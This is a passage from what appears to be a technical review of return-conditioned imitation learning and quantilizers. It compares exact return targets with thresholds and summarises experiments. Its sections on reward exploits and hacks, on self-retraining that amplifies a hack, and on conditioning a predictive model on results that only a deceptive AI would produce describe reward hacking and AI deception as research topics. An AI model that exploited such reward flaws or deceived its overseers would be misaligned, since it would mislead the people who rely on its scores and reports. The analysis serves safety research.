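In the bridge example, the divergence on a closed-bridge day is 99, but only 8.3% of successful demonstrations met a closed bridge, so the total is 0.083 × 99, or 8.2. The success rate rises from 10.9% to 100%, a relative gain that is also 8.2, as Russo's identity requires. If the weights came from the states that the policy itself visits, the closed bridge would have a weight of 0.9 and the total would be 89. The limit allows only small changes in states where the demonstrators usually succeeded, but large ones in states where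 they rarely did, and the remaining ways to succeed there may be desperate.

When the demonstrators' choices hardly affect success, the policy hardly changes. In the earlier example of two nearly identical slot machines, both the χ² divergence and the relative gain are 0.0001. Russo considers this the method's characteristic failure, and a safe one because it is visible. An engineer can calculate the divergence by comparing the two networks' action probabilities in the states that successful recordings visited, without any new plays or labels.

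Russo proposes this number as a forecast of improvement, but it could serve equally well as a warning about hidden harm. A value near zero means that the policy has stayed close to what the demonstrators did. A value of 99 in one state means that the policy relies there on an action they almost never took, and a person could review that action before the policy is used.

All of this applies to a fixed set of demonstrations. Russo shows that if the engineer instead takes one small training step on the successful plays, collects new plays with the updated policy, and repeats, the procedure is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximizing reward. The restraint therefore comes from keeping the original data.

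### A return threshold as a substitute goal

Conditioning on a threshold can lower the average return, as noted earlier. Russo measures this risk by comparing a threshold with the faithful label, the earlier one that makes a play a success with probability equal to its return. For a single choice, the two gains in average return are related by

gain with threshold / gain with faithful label = (spread with threshold / spread with faithful label) × correlation

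The spread is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their average. The correlation is between the two sets of success rates. A threshold helps by separating the actions more sharply and hurts if it ranks them differently.

The earlier choice between a certain 10 points and a 1% chance of 100 shows both effects. The faithful label has a spread of 0.82 and raises the average by 3.7 points. A threshold of 10 has a spread of 0.98 and ranks the two options correctly, so its gain is 1.2 times as large. A threshold of 100 has a spread of 1, but only the 1% chance can pass it, so the correlation is −1 and the average falls by 1.22 times as much as the faithful label raises it.

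In Russo's illustration, the demonstrators choose with equal probability among 100 slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. The special machine averages 0.9, with payouts clustered near that value. The table uses this example but, for simplicity, gives all 99 ordinary machines the same payout distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

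| What counts as success | Special machine succeeds | Ordinary machine succeeds | Share of special machine afterwards | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (demonstrators) | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payout above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

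A threshold of 0.8 gives more than twice the gain of the faithful label, because the special machine nearly always pays more than 0.8 and the others usually don't. But the ordinary machines pay more than 0.99 more often than the special one does, and at that threshold the policy's average payout drops below the demonstrators'. The policy still satisfies its label in the sense that it exceeds 0.99 slightly more often than the demonstrators did.

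Russo adds that this trade-off applies to cloning the top few percent of recordings as well, and to conditioning on an exact return.

### Three one-step games

Chen and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer as a model that simply outputs the optimal actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built three one-step games, each with a small probability ε, that show how far return conditioning can fall short of optimal when outcomes depend partly on chance. They analyze exact return targets, and the same formula gives the result for thresholds.

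The simplest game has one action, which gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A user who asks for a return of 1 gets ε on average, and no policy can do better because there is only one action.

In the game described earlier, the demonstrators rarely take the better action, and a policy conditioned on a return of 1, exact or threshold, takes it only half the time. A target of 0 doesn't help, because "at least 0" reproduces the demonstrators' behavior and "exactly 0" imitates their failures.

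Exact targets and thresholds come apart in the remaining game. A safe action always pays 1 − ε, a gamble pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0, and the demonstrators choose each half the time. "Exactly 1" never picks the safe action, because the safe action never pays exactly 1. "At least 1 − ε" accepts every safe play and the winning gambles, so it picks the safe action with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ε) = 1 / (1 + ε)

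With ε = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Target | Safe action, exact target | Average payout | Safe action, threshold | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | undefined | – | 91% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 | 91% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |

The exact target is slightly better if the user knows that 0.9 is the right number, because it excludes the lucky gambles. Setting the target too low does less harm with a threshold, since any threshold above 0 and up to 0.9 gives the same policy. A target of 1 is too high and fails equally badly in either form, so in this game the height of the target matters more than the choice between the two forms.

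Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how far an exact-return policy can fall short of its target when the game is nearly free of luck. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Suppose that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε at any step, and that the demonstrators earn the commanded return with probability at least α. Then

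target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For a game of 10 steps with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, or one surprise in a hundred steps, the bound is 12 points, which exceeds the maximum score, so it guarantees nothing. With ε = 0 the shortfall is zero, and a target equal to the best achievable return yields an optimal policy.

Averaging out the luck works here too, as it did in the earlier lottery. The gamble's label becomes 0.1 and the safe action's stays at 0.9, so a policy conditioned on either "at least 0.9" or "exactly 0.9" always picks the safe action. Schmidhuber proposed a version of this averaging in the original report on the method, using estimates of expected rewards as the training commands.

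Expected rewards don't help with the closed bridge. Driving through the garden always gets the parcel there on time, so its expected reward equals its best reward. The program would correctly label it as the action that succeeds, and a policy conditioned on success would still choose it on nine days out of ten.

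## What each selects when high returns are rare

Users usually ask for high returns, which few recordings contain and which lie in the tail of the return distribution. How much the choice between "exactly r" and "at least r" matters there depends on how fast the number of recordings falls as the return rises.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. One play in 44 scores at least 2 standard deviations above the average, one in 741 at least 3, and one in about 31,600 at least 4. The tail of a Pareto distribution, which often describes wealth, thins out much more slowly. With a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 point, the share of plays that score at least x is 1/x².

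| Returns | Request | q | 1/q | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | At least 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 2.37 |
| Normal | At least 3 | 0.135% | 741 | 3.28 |
| Normal | At least 4 | 0.0032% | 31,600 | 4.23 |
| Pareto | At least 10 | 1% | 100 | 20 |
| Pareto | At least 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 200 |

When returns are normally distributed, conditioning on a return of exactly 3 gives nearly the same result as conditioning on at least 3, because most plays that pass a high threshold only just pass it. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that fewer than 1% of values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. The average overshoot shrinks as the threshold rises, from 0.37 standard deviations at a threshold of 2 to 0.23 at a threshold of 4.

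If returns follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, a user who asks for at least some threshold gets a/(a − 1) times that threshold on average. For a threshold of 10, the average is 20 when a is 2 and 30 when a is 1.5, and it is infinite when a is 1 or less. A user who asks for exactly 10 gets 10 whatever the exponent. The choice between an exact target and a threshold therefore matters more to a user who wants a modest result when the tail is fat.

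The 1/q column also gives the threshold's limit on hidden cost, as a multiple of the demonstrators' hidden cost. For an exact target, the limit depends on the width of the band of returns that counts as a match. If the band extends 1% on either side of the target, the limit at 3 standard deviations is about 3,800, five times the threshold's limit of 741. For a Pareto return of 10 it is 2,500, which is 25 times the threshold's limit of 100, because so many of the plays that pass the threshold lie far above it.

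Fat tails also make the KL divergence a poor measure of closeness. Suppose a policy copies the Pareto demonstrators, except that once in 100,000 plays it imitates a play that scored at least a million. Such plays average two million, so the policy's average return rises from 2 to 22. Its KL divergence from the demonstrators is only 0.00015, compared with 4.6 for "at least 10", which averages 20. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a distribution's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, then however small the allowed divergence, some policy within it has an average return as high as anyone likes. The change is visible in the likelihood ratio, because plays scoring at least a million are now ten million times as common as before. Conditioning on "at least 10" makes no play more than 100 times as common.

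### When part of the score is error

A high score can come from a good play or from a scoring error. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask how conditioning on U ≥ t affects V. They remark that this could describe a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random. They are interested in Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

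If V and the error X are independent, the effect of raising t depends on their tails. When the error has a sufficiently thin tail and V has no upper bound, the average of V rises without limit as t rises. When the error has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average of V returns to what it was before selection. This second case is called catastrophic Goodhart, and in it scores keep rising while the plays behind them are no better on average than ordinary ones.

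These theorems concern thresholds, but the same calculation works for exact targets. In the next table, V is standard normal, so the demonstrators' average is 0. The error is either standard normal or Pareto with exponent 2.

| Error | Score | Average true value, exact target | Average true value, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Normal | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Pareto | 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
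| Pareto | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With normal error, half of any extra score is true value, and the threshold does slightly better because it includes some higher scores. With Pareto error, the plays with higher scores have the largest errors, so including them lowers the average true value. But an exact target helps only a little, while lowering the target from 10 to 4 more than triples the true value under either request.

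*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total. Under normal distributions, two moderately high parts are far more probable than one extreme part, so both parts usually contribute to a high total. Under heavy tails, one extreme part is more probable, so nearly all of the total comes from whichever part has the heavier tail.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two real reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. One model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did the other's for 16,000 texts written by a language model, though the second model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the language model would write it with a probability of about e to the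 power −1,340. So the two models' scores seem to have thin tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that later models' scores may not, and that the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value V. One update to *When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers a case in which V is normally distributed and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Every error is thin-tailed and the best options are scored perfectly, yet nearly all very high scores come from mediocre options with a large error. As a result, no threshold, however high, raises the average true value much above 1.

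The result can also be worse than ordinary behavior. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a model in which large errors tend to occur when the true value is small. When the error has a tail exponent of 2, the average error above a threshold of m is about 2m, the same doubling as in the first table. The true value, which normally averages 1, falls to about 1/m², or 0.01 for a threshold of 10. An exact target of 10 gives about 0.02, which is only slightly better.

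### An exploit among the high scores

Errors can also take the form of a single trick. Suppose that 0.1% of trajectories use an exploit that always scores exactly 6, and that the rest follow a standard normal distribution. Under a threshold of t, the exploit's share is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × P(Z ≥ t))

where Z is a standard normal score. The exploit passes every threshold up to 6, while fewer and fewer ordinary plays do.

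| Target | Exploit's share, threshold | Exploit's share, exact target | Exact target, if the exploit's score varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 43% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 0% | 29% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a threshold of about 3.1, half the selected plays are the exploit, because ordinary plays that score high enough to pass are as rare as the exploit. An exact target of 2, 3 or 4 never selects the exploit, because the exploit never earns those scores. An exact target of 6 selects almost only the exploit. If plays within 0.05 of the target count as matches, fewer than one in a million selected plays are ordinary.

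This protection depends on the exploit having a fixed score far from the target. The last column instead assumes that the exploit's score varies around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. An exact target of 3 is still safe, but at a target of 4 the exploit accounts for more than a quarter of the matches, and above about 4.15 it accounts for most of them. If an exploit earned only 2.5 points, it would be worse for a user who asks for exactly 2.5 than for one who asks for at least 2.

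The threshold has the lower limit on hidden cost here, although the exact target does less harm. For a target of 3, the limit is 426 times the demonstrators' cost under the threshold and about 2,260 times that cost under an exact target with the same 0.05 band. If only the exploit does harm, the threshold's actual cost equals its limit and the exact target's is zero.

The average return can be a warning sign of an exploit. The average for "at least 3" would be 3.28 without the exploit and is 4.44 with it. An average far above the threshold means that either the tail is fat or a separate group of plays has much higher returns than the others, and a person can then watch a few of those plays.

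As the return threshold rises, the share of selected plays that are exploits grows more slowly if ordinary returns have a fat tail, because ordinary plays also reach high scores. If ordinary returns follow the Pareto distribution, and the exploit scores 60 and is as rare as before, it accounts for 9% of plays that earn at least 10 and 29% of those that earn at least 20.

### Who produces the rarest results

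In the courier game, the same people produce both the low scores and the high ones. For a model trained on text from the internet, the best results may come from a different kind of author than the rest. Jermyn worries, for example, that heavy selection leads a model to imitate a deceptive AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) covers this in more detail.

They treat a language model as a predictor of the world. Given part of a document, the model estimates what kind of situation would have produced it and continues accordingly. Their example is a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely source was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, machines had improved so much that a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer.

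The most likely source of an outstanding result may be a capable AI system with harmful aims. Even if the training data contains nothing written by such a system, a good predictor assigns some probability that one exists, and that probability rises when the request is for something people almost never manage. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. People are so unlikely to write one by then that a document written to deceive its readers may be the more likely explanation.

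The arithmetic is the same as for the exploit. Suppose the model puts the probability that such an AI system exists at one in 10,000, and assumes it could produce whatever the user asks for. If human authors would meet the request one time in 100, the AI accounts for about 1% of the results. If they would meet it one time in 10,000, the AI accounts for half, and if one time in a million, 99%. Hubinger and colleagues call the baseline probability of such a system a floor, meaning that requests human authors are less likely than this to meet are unsafe.

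They consider several ways to make the AI author less likely, such as adding a news report of a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. None of these lowers the probability below the floor, because a sufficiently capable system could have forged the report too. Their simplest proposal is to ask only for what a human would probably produce, which in the terms used here is an upper limit on the target.

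One way to set this limit is to use an exact target or a band, which would exclude a machine that always plays far above human level. This is less reliable against deception. A target of 4 excludes the exploit with its fixed score of 6, but a system that can forge whatever evidence the user asks for can also write at exactly the level of a good human researcher. Asking for that level still helps, because human authors produce such work fairly often, which keeps the request well above the floor.

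### Too few recordings

The examples so far assume that the engineer knows the base distribution. In practice, the engineer has a finite set of recordings, in which rare returns are scarce or missing.

Return coverage, written α, is the base probability of seeing the commanded return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall for games nearly free of luck. The bound contains 1/α, so it weakens as the target becomes rarer. In the earlier 10-step game with one surprise in a thousand steps, the bound was 1.2 points at 10% coverage. At 1% coverage it is 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum score and so guarantees nothing.

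An appendix proves a matching bound for top-% cloning, with the cutoff in place of the target and the chance of reaching the cutoff in place of α. A return of at least r is at least as likely as a return of exactly r, so the threshold's guarantee is at least as good. The threshold's bound limits how far the policy falls below the cutoff, but not how far it falls below the average of the plays that reached the cutoff.

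A second pair of bounds deals with learning from N recordings. They limit how much worse the trained policy does than the policy that unlimited data would give. Leaving out constants, and the error that remains when no available policy fits the data perfectly, they are

exact target: (C / α) × H² × (log(|Π| / δ) / N)^(1/4)

top-% cloning: C′ × H² × (log(|Π| / δ) / (ρN))^(1/4)

H is the number of steps, |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The share of recordings that cloning keeps is ρ. C and C′ measure how much more often the policy visits a state than the training data did, where the training data are all the recordings for the exact target and only the kept ones for cloning. (The formal statement for cloning has (1 − ρ)N where the main text has ρN. The main text must be right, since ρN is the number of recordings that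 cloning keeps.)

When high returns are rare, cloning has fewer recordings to learn from, and the exact target's bound is multiplied by a large factor, 1/α. With 10,000 recordings and both α and ρ at 1%, the parts of the bounds that depend on these numbers are 100 × 10,000^(−1/4) = 10 for the exact target and 100^(−1/4) = 0.32 for cloning. Because of the fourth root, halving α means 16 times as many recordings are needed to keep the exact target's bound the same.

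These are worst-case limits. The limit for the exact target may be quite loose, because the factor 1/α doesn't reflect what a return-conditioned network can learn from the 9,900 recordings that cloning discards.

Both methods fail in some games. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with no randomness in which the first action leads to one of two jobs. In the better job, the right action gives 1 point per step, and the demonstrators choose it 10% of the time. In the worse job, it gives half a point, and they choose it 50% of the time. In either job, the player gets no more points after one wrong action.

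To earn 3 points in the better job, a demonstrator has to choose correctly three times, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. The worse job takes six correct choices, but that happens once in 64 attempts. So a policy conditioned on at least 3 points chooses the worse job 94% of the time, and conditioning on exactly 3 has much the same effect. Each additional point in the target multiplies the odds of choosing the worse job by 2.5.

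The preference reverses only when the target is more than half a point per step, which the worse job cannot achieve. In a game of 20 steps, that means more than 10 points, and fewer than one demonstration in 10 billion scores that high. The number of demonstrations needed grows like 10^(H/2) for a game of H steps, so every two extra steps multiply it by ten.

Dynamic programming, the standard alternative, avoids the problem by estimating the value of each action separately and then combining the best ones. It needs data on each step, but not on a whole successful play, and the right action in the better job appears in 10% of the recorded visits. This is a drawback for anyone who values mildness, because the resulting policy reliably produces a play that demonstrators produce less than once in 10 billion attempts, so its likelihood ratio is above 10 billion. The return-conditioned policy fails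 to find the best play for the same reason that it stays close to the demonstrators.

### Targets above every recorded return

Neither conditional is defined for a target above every return in the data. This can happen even when the demonstrators are capable of reaching the target. Among 1,000 recordings with normally distributed returns, there is a 26% chance that none scores at least 3 standard deviations above the average, and a 97% chance that none scores at least 4. If exactly one recording qualifies, the ideal policy copies that play, including whatever was odd about it.

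A trained network still outputs an action, by extending whatever pattern it has learned. In the courier game, where higher targets go with more park crossings, a network given a target of 5 points would probably cross the park every time, which would damage the flower beds but do no other harm. In the exploit example, the recordings closest to a target of 8 are the exploit plays at 6, so a network given a target of either exactly 8 or at least 8 would quite possibly use the exploit. Even an exact target of 5, which never selects the exploit in theory, is risky with real data. Among 10,000 recordings there are about ten exploit plays at 6 and probably no ordinary play above 4, so the network has to interpolate between the exploit plays and ordinary plays with lower scores.

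Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether extrapolation could be useful. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a wall in it and earns reward at a goal. Some recordings begin at the start position and go upward without reaching the goal, and others begin on the left side and do reach it. The network then has to get from the start position to the goal, earning a return that no recording from there achieved. A simple network that reads only the current state and the target return did almost as well as the methods based on dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer, which also reads the history, failed completely and copied the upward recordings to their end.

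The simple network also failed once the data included recordings that go from the start position to the right. The paper concludes that the unreachable target had not guided the network in the first case either. The network had fallen back on the most common behavior, which happened to lead upward into an area where other recordings showed the way to the goal.

The policy responded to an impossible request by acting like an ordinary demonstrator. That is disappointing for a user who wanted a high score, but good by the fourth criterion of mildness. However, this was only one simple simulation, and the network had no nearby exploit to extend.

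Before accepting a target, an engineer can check how many recordings meet it and lower the target until there are enough. Sorting the returns is sufficient for a threshold, but for an exact target the engineer also has to decide how close a return must be to count as a match, which depends on how far the network generalizes.

### Retraining on the policy's own plays

Another way to get more high-scoring recordings is to let the policy play, add its plays to the data and train again. In a game without luck, this doesn't change the policy if the target, whether exact or a threshold, stays fixed. For example, every play from a policy conditioned on at least r earns at least r, so conditioning again keeps all of them in the same proportions. With a threshold of 2 in the exploit example, the exploit's share stays at 4% from the first round to the tenth. Small copying errors could still accumulate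 over many rounds. In games with luck, the policy does change, as in the earlier example where the better of two options became more common each time.

A target that moves with the data behaves very differently. For example, the quantilizer that Marks describes under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* aims for the top 5% of the returns seen so far, so each round can multiply the share of any high-scoring behavior by 20. If one episode in 10,000 contains a hack, meaning a trick that earns a very high score without doing the task, and each round trains only on fresh episodes, the share of episodes with the hack can reach 0.2% after one round, 4% after two and 80% after three.

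| Round | Hack's share, fresh episodes only | Hack's share, half of the data from the original demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

In the first step, the top 5% of 10,000 episodes is 500 episodes, one of which is the hack, so the hack's share is 0.2%. Harmless behavior shifts just as fast. If returns are normally distributed, the cutoff rises from 1.6 standard deviations above the original average in the first round to 2.8 in the second and 3.7 in the third. By then, the top 5% corresponds to the top 1 in 8,000 original episodes.

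Researchers disagree about whether a real network would start this slowly. The case for a slow start is that the network learns to predict the 500 best episodes, only one of which is a hack. If it switched to hacking every time, it would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should raise the probability of the hack only slightly.

The objection is that a capable network learns how its environment works, possibly from a single example. Suppose scores have always followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the 95th percentile is about 125. Then one episode scores 10,000. A network that revises its idea of what scores are possible might conclude that the true 95th percentile is far above 125, and its behavior could change at once. Another worry is that if the agent's goal is to get a particular score, a hack that gives it full control over the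 score is an excellent way to do so, even when the target is modest.

Both points can be answered from how the method works. The program calculates the target from a stored list of past episodes, so the network's estimate of the distribution isn't used to set it. Conditioning imitates past episodes instead of maximizing the chance of success, so it gives the agent no reason to take control to hit exactly 125.

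The reply is convincing for a network that has learned the conditional distribution accurately. It is weaker for an imperfect network, which may generalize from one striking example in ways that the training data don't determine. Even the optimistic side predicts only a delay, with the hack becoming the normal behavior by the third round. Before then, people who examine the 10,000 episodes of each round have about 20 hacks to find after the first round and 400 after the second.

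Suppose the target return is exactly the 95th percentile and a reward hack scores far above it. No training example then pairs the hack with that target, so the network isn't trained to imitate the hack when conditioned on that return. This holds only while hacks make up less than 5% of the data, because above that share the 95th percentile is itself the hack's score.

One proposed safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human demonstrations in every round. This slows the hack but doesn't stop it, as the right-hand column of the table shows. With half the data original, the policy still selects the top 5%, so the hack's share of the data multiplies by about 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 each round instead of 20. In general, the factor is the share of new data divided by q, so for a top 5% request the growth stops only if at least 95% of the data are original.

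Keeping half the original data protects the model when nobody requests a high return, since at least half of the behavior it learns is then human, but it can't do so when someone requests the top 5%, because that request selects from the other half. A fixed cutoff calculated from the original demonstrations works better. The hack then stays at 0.2% in a game without luck, and the limit on hidden cost stays at 20 times the demonstrators' average, but scores stop improving after the first round.

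Feeding a language model's output back into it creates a further complication, which Hubinger and colleagues describe. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each pass makes the material look less like human work. Training on AI-written text also makes the model more likely to predict an AI author for the next text. Retraining therefore raises the predicted share of AI authors at every level of quality, including the modest levels where an exact target or a low threshold would otherwise mostly select people.

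## What experiments with thresholds and exact targets have found

Most experiments with return targets measure how high the policy scores. Some also measure how closely the score follows the target, but hardly any measure harm that the score leaves out. Carey's 2019 experiments with quantilizers are the clearest exception.

### Cloning the top share of human games

Carey took three standard test environments and changed the reward, so that the agent earns points for something that the designer only partly wants.

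| Environment | The agent's reward | What the designer wants | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Distance to the right, at every step | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

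People produced all the recordings. Carey played Mountain Car by hand and shared the Hopper games with a student volunteer. (The numbers given for the two Hopper players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is a misprint.) The pinball games come from a public collection.

The quantilizers imitate the top fraction q of the recordings, ranked by the agent's reward, so the study tests a threshold and not an exact target. Carey compares them with a network that imitates every recording and with a reinforcement learning program that maximizes the reward, using five random seeds.

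The maximizers earned high rewards but did badly by the designer's measure in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in each environment. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation, a much weaker result than the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines". Larger values of q brought no substantial gain over imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

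The one clear success also lies outside the 0.125 to 0.5 range that the paper's methods section gives for q. The paper reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. At q = 0.01, the Hopper network learns from about 38 recordings, and a play can become 100 times as common as it was among the players. Carey's theory gives no guarantee in Hopper at any q. According to Carey, the quantilizer did well there because the players who leaned forward most also did better by the designer's measure.

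Mountain Car probably shows the reverse. Its reward adds up over the steps, so a player who lingers on the right-hand hill outranks one who finishes quickly, and a threshold favors slow games. Video Pinball is the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee, but the top 10% of its data is only 38 games, very few for a network that learns from screen images. Staying close to human play was enough to avoid the exploits in these tests. Selecting the top share of games helped only where the reward ranked the players roughly as the designer would have.

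### Top-share cloning against a high exact target

Chen and colleagues introduced top-% cloning in 2021 to test whether their own method, the Decision Transformer, simply imitates a subset of its data. They used the Atari recordings and scale described earlier, along with D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behavior that most later work also uses. On D4RL, a score of 100 is expert level.

| Data | Exact target | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
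|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot tasks, one mediocre policy | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Four robot tasks, an agent's whole training history | 51.0 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

The first two rows average the scores of four simulated robots. The paper reports an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer on these eight datasets, but its eight scores average 54.9. Cloning the top 10% averages 56.7. When a single mediocre policy produced all the data, the best tenth is hardly better than the rest, and every method scores about 60. When the data mix good and bad play, cloning the top 10% scores almost three times as much as cloning everything, and slightly more than conditioning on an exact target.

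On Atari, the threshold method performs badly. The top 10% of the data is only 50,000 steps, and a network trained on so few images plays Breakout far worse than one trained to copy all the games, good and bad. The Decision Transformer trains on all the steps and uses the return input to distinguish good play from bad.

The Atari comparison changes two things at once, because cloning uses a threshold and also discards 90% of the data, so it doesn't establish that exact targets work better than thresholds. A network could learn "at least r" commands from every recording, as Ashley and colleagues showed on a small scale with "more than" commands, but nobody has run that version on these games. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the target at the highest possible return to get expert behavior. An exact target and a threshold select the same plays at the highest return in the data, so tests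 of peak scores are of little use for telling them apart.

In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain and top-% cloning, two return-conditioned networks, and two dynamic programming methods. In one set of tests, a point moves across a plane with a goal region in the middle. The data come from a random walk that drifts toward the top right, and the same walk is scored in three ways.

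- The dense reward is 1 at the goal and fades gradually with distance from it.
- The sparse reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 at the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

With the dense reward, the return-conditioned networks did well, though not as well as the better of the two dynamic programming methods. With the sparse reward, they struggled. With the ring, they never reached a positive return, because even a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends too long in the ring to end above zero. Almost no recordings there match a request for a high return, whether the request is for an exact value or a threshold.

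On D4RL, dynamic programming beat cloning and return conditioning on most datasets, most clearly in mazes where a method has to join pieces of different recordings. The exception was a pen-handling task with only 25 human recordings, all of good quality, where the Decision Transformer came out ahead. With 5,000 expert recordings of the same task, dynamic programming caught up. Small differences mean little, because the figures are averages over only three seeds and each method's result is the best from four settings.

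*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RvS, a return-conditioned network that has no transformer and matches the Decision Transformer on most of D4RL's locomotion datasets with a small fraction of the parameters. Most of the performance seems to come from the return input.

### Whether the policy earns the return that the user commands

A policy conditioned on an exact return r, unlike one conditioned on a threshold, should earn about r and not much more. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by varying the target over a wide range. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the game Seaquest, the policy earned more than any recording when the target was set that high.

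Newer tests have been much less favorable. In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained on Hopper data matched its target return only where the data contained many recordings with similar returns. It missed targets that few recordings reached and targets above the highest recorded return.

Yang and Zhang (2026) measured the problem on nine D4RL datasets in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. For each dataset, they swept the target from the minimum to the maximum return in steps of 100, ran 30 episodes per target, and calculated the typical gap between commanded and achieved score (the root mean squared error, on a scale where an expert scores 100). The table lists this tracking error beside each program's average score in ordinary use, with a high target.

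| Program | Tracking error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| DC, a later variant | 17.9 | 82.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT, Yang and Zhang's own | 9.0 | 95.2 |

An error of 21 is large, since a policy that ignored the targets and always scored 50 would have an error of 29 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. On HalfCheetah data from one mediocre policy, the target had essentially no effect on the Decision Transformer. Its error was 29.2, while a policy that always scored 43, about what the Decision Transformer earns there, would have an error of 29.7. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which is designed to fix this problem, had an average error of 18.6 and did worse than the original on one HalfCheetah dataset (50 against 31).

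Part of this gap comes from the data. If all the recordings came from one policy with about a third of an expert's score, few of them can be near 10 or near 90, so the network has to extrapolate for most of the sweep. The return-conditioned distribution is close to undefined at those targets, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that training doesn't constrain what the policy does with a target far above the data. On HalfCheetah, the policy behaved much as usual when given such a target. That is a good way to fail by the fourth criterion of mildness, but it makes the target useless for controlling the policy.

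QT and QCS add a learned value function, which estimates how much return an action will lead to, and push the policy toward actions with high estimates. According to Yang and Zhang, this often happens whatever target the user enters. On one Walker dataset, QT's error was 63.7, close to the 69 of a policy that always scored QT's best result. Both methods therefore score better than the Decision Transformer but respond little to a request for a modest return.

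### Following the target with the help of a value function

The two newest programs in this line use a value function to hit the target instead of to exceed it. Pei and colleagues' program, Doctor, works in four steps every time it acts:

1. It draws a number of returns from a narrow band around the return still to be earned.
2. Its transformer proposes an action for each of them.
3. Its value function estimates the return that each action will lead to.
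4. It takes the action whose estimate is closest to the target.

On three datasets from mediocre policies, its average error was 16.2 for HalfCheetah, 10.4 for Hopper and 12.0 for Walker, compared with 26.2, 12.9 and 28.6 without the checking steps. In a small maze where the agent earns more the nearer it stays to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The lowest target may be out of reach, because earning only 10 points over a 300-step episode would mean staying about 3.4 units from the goal on average, which the maze may not allow.

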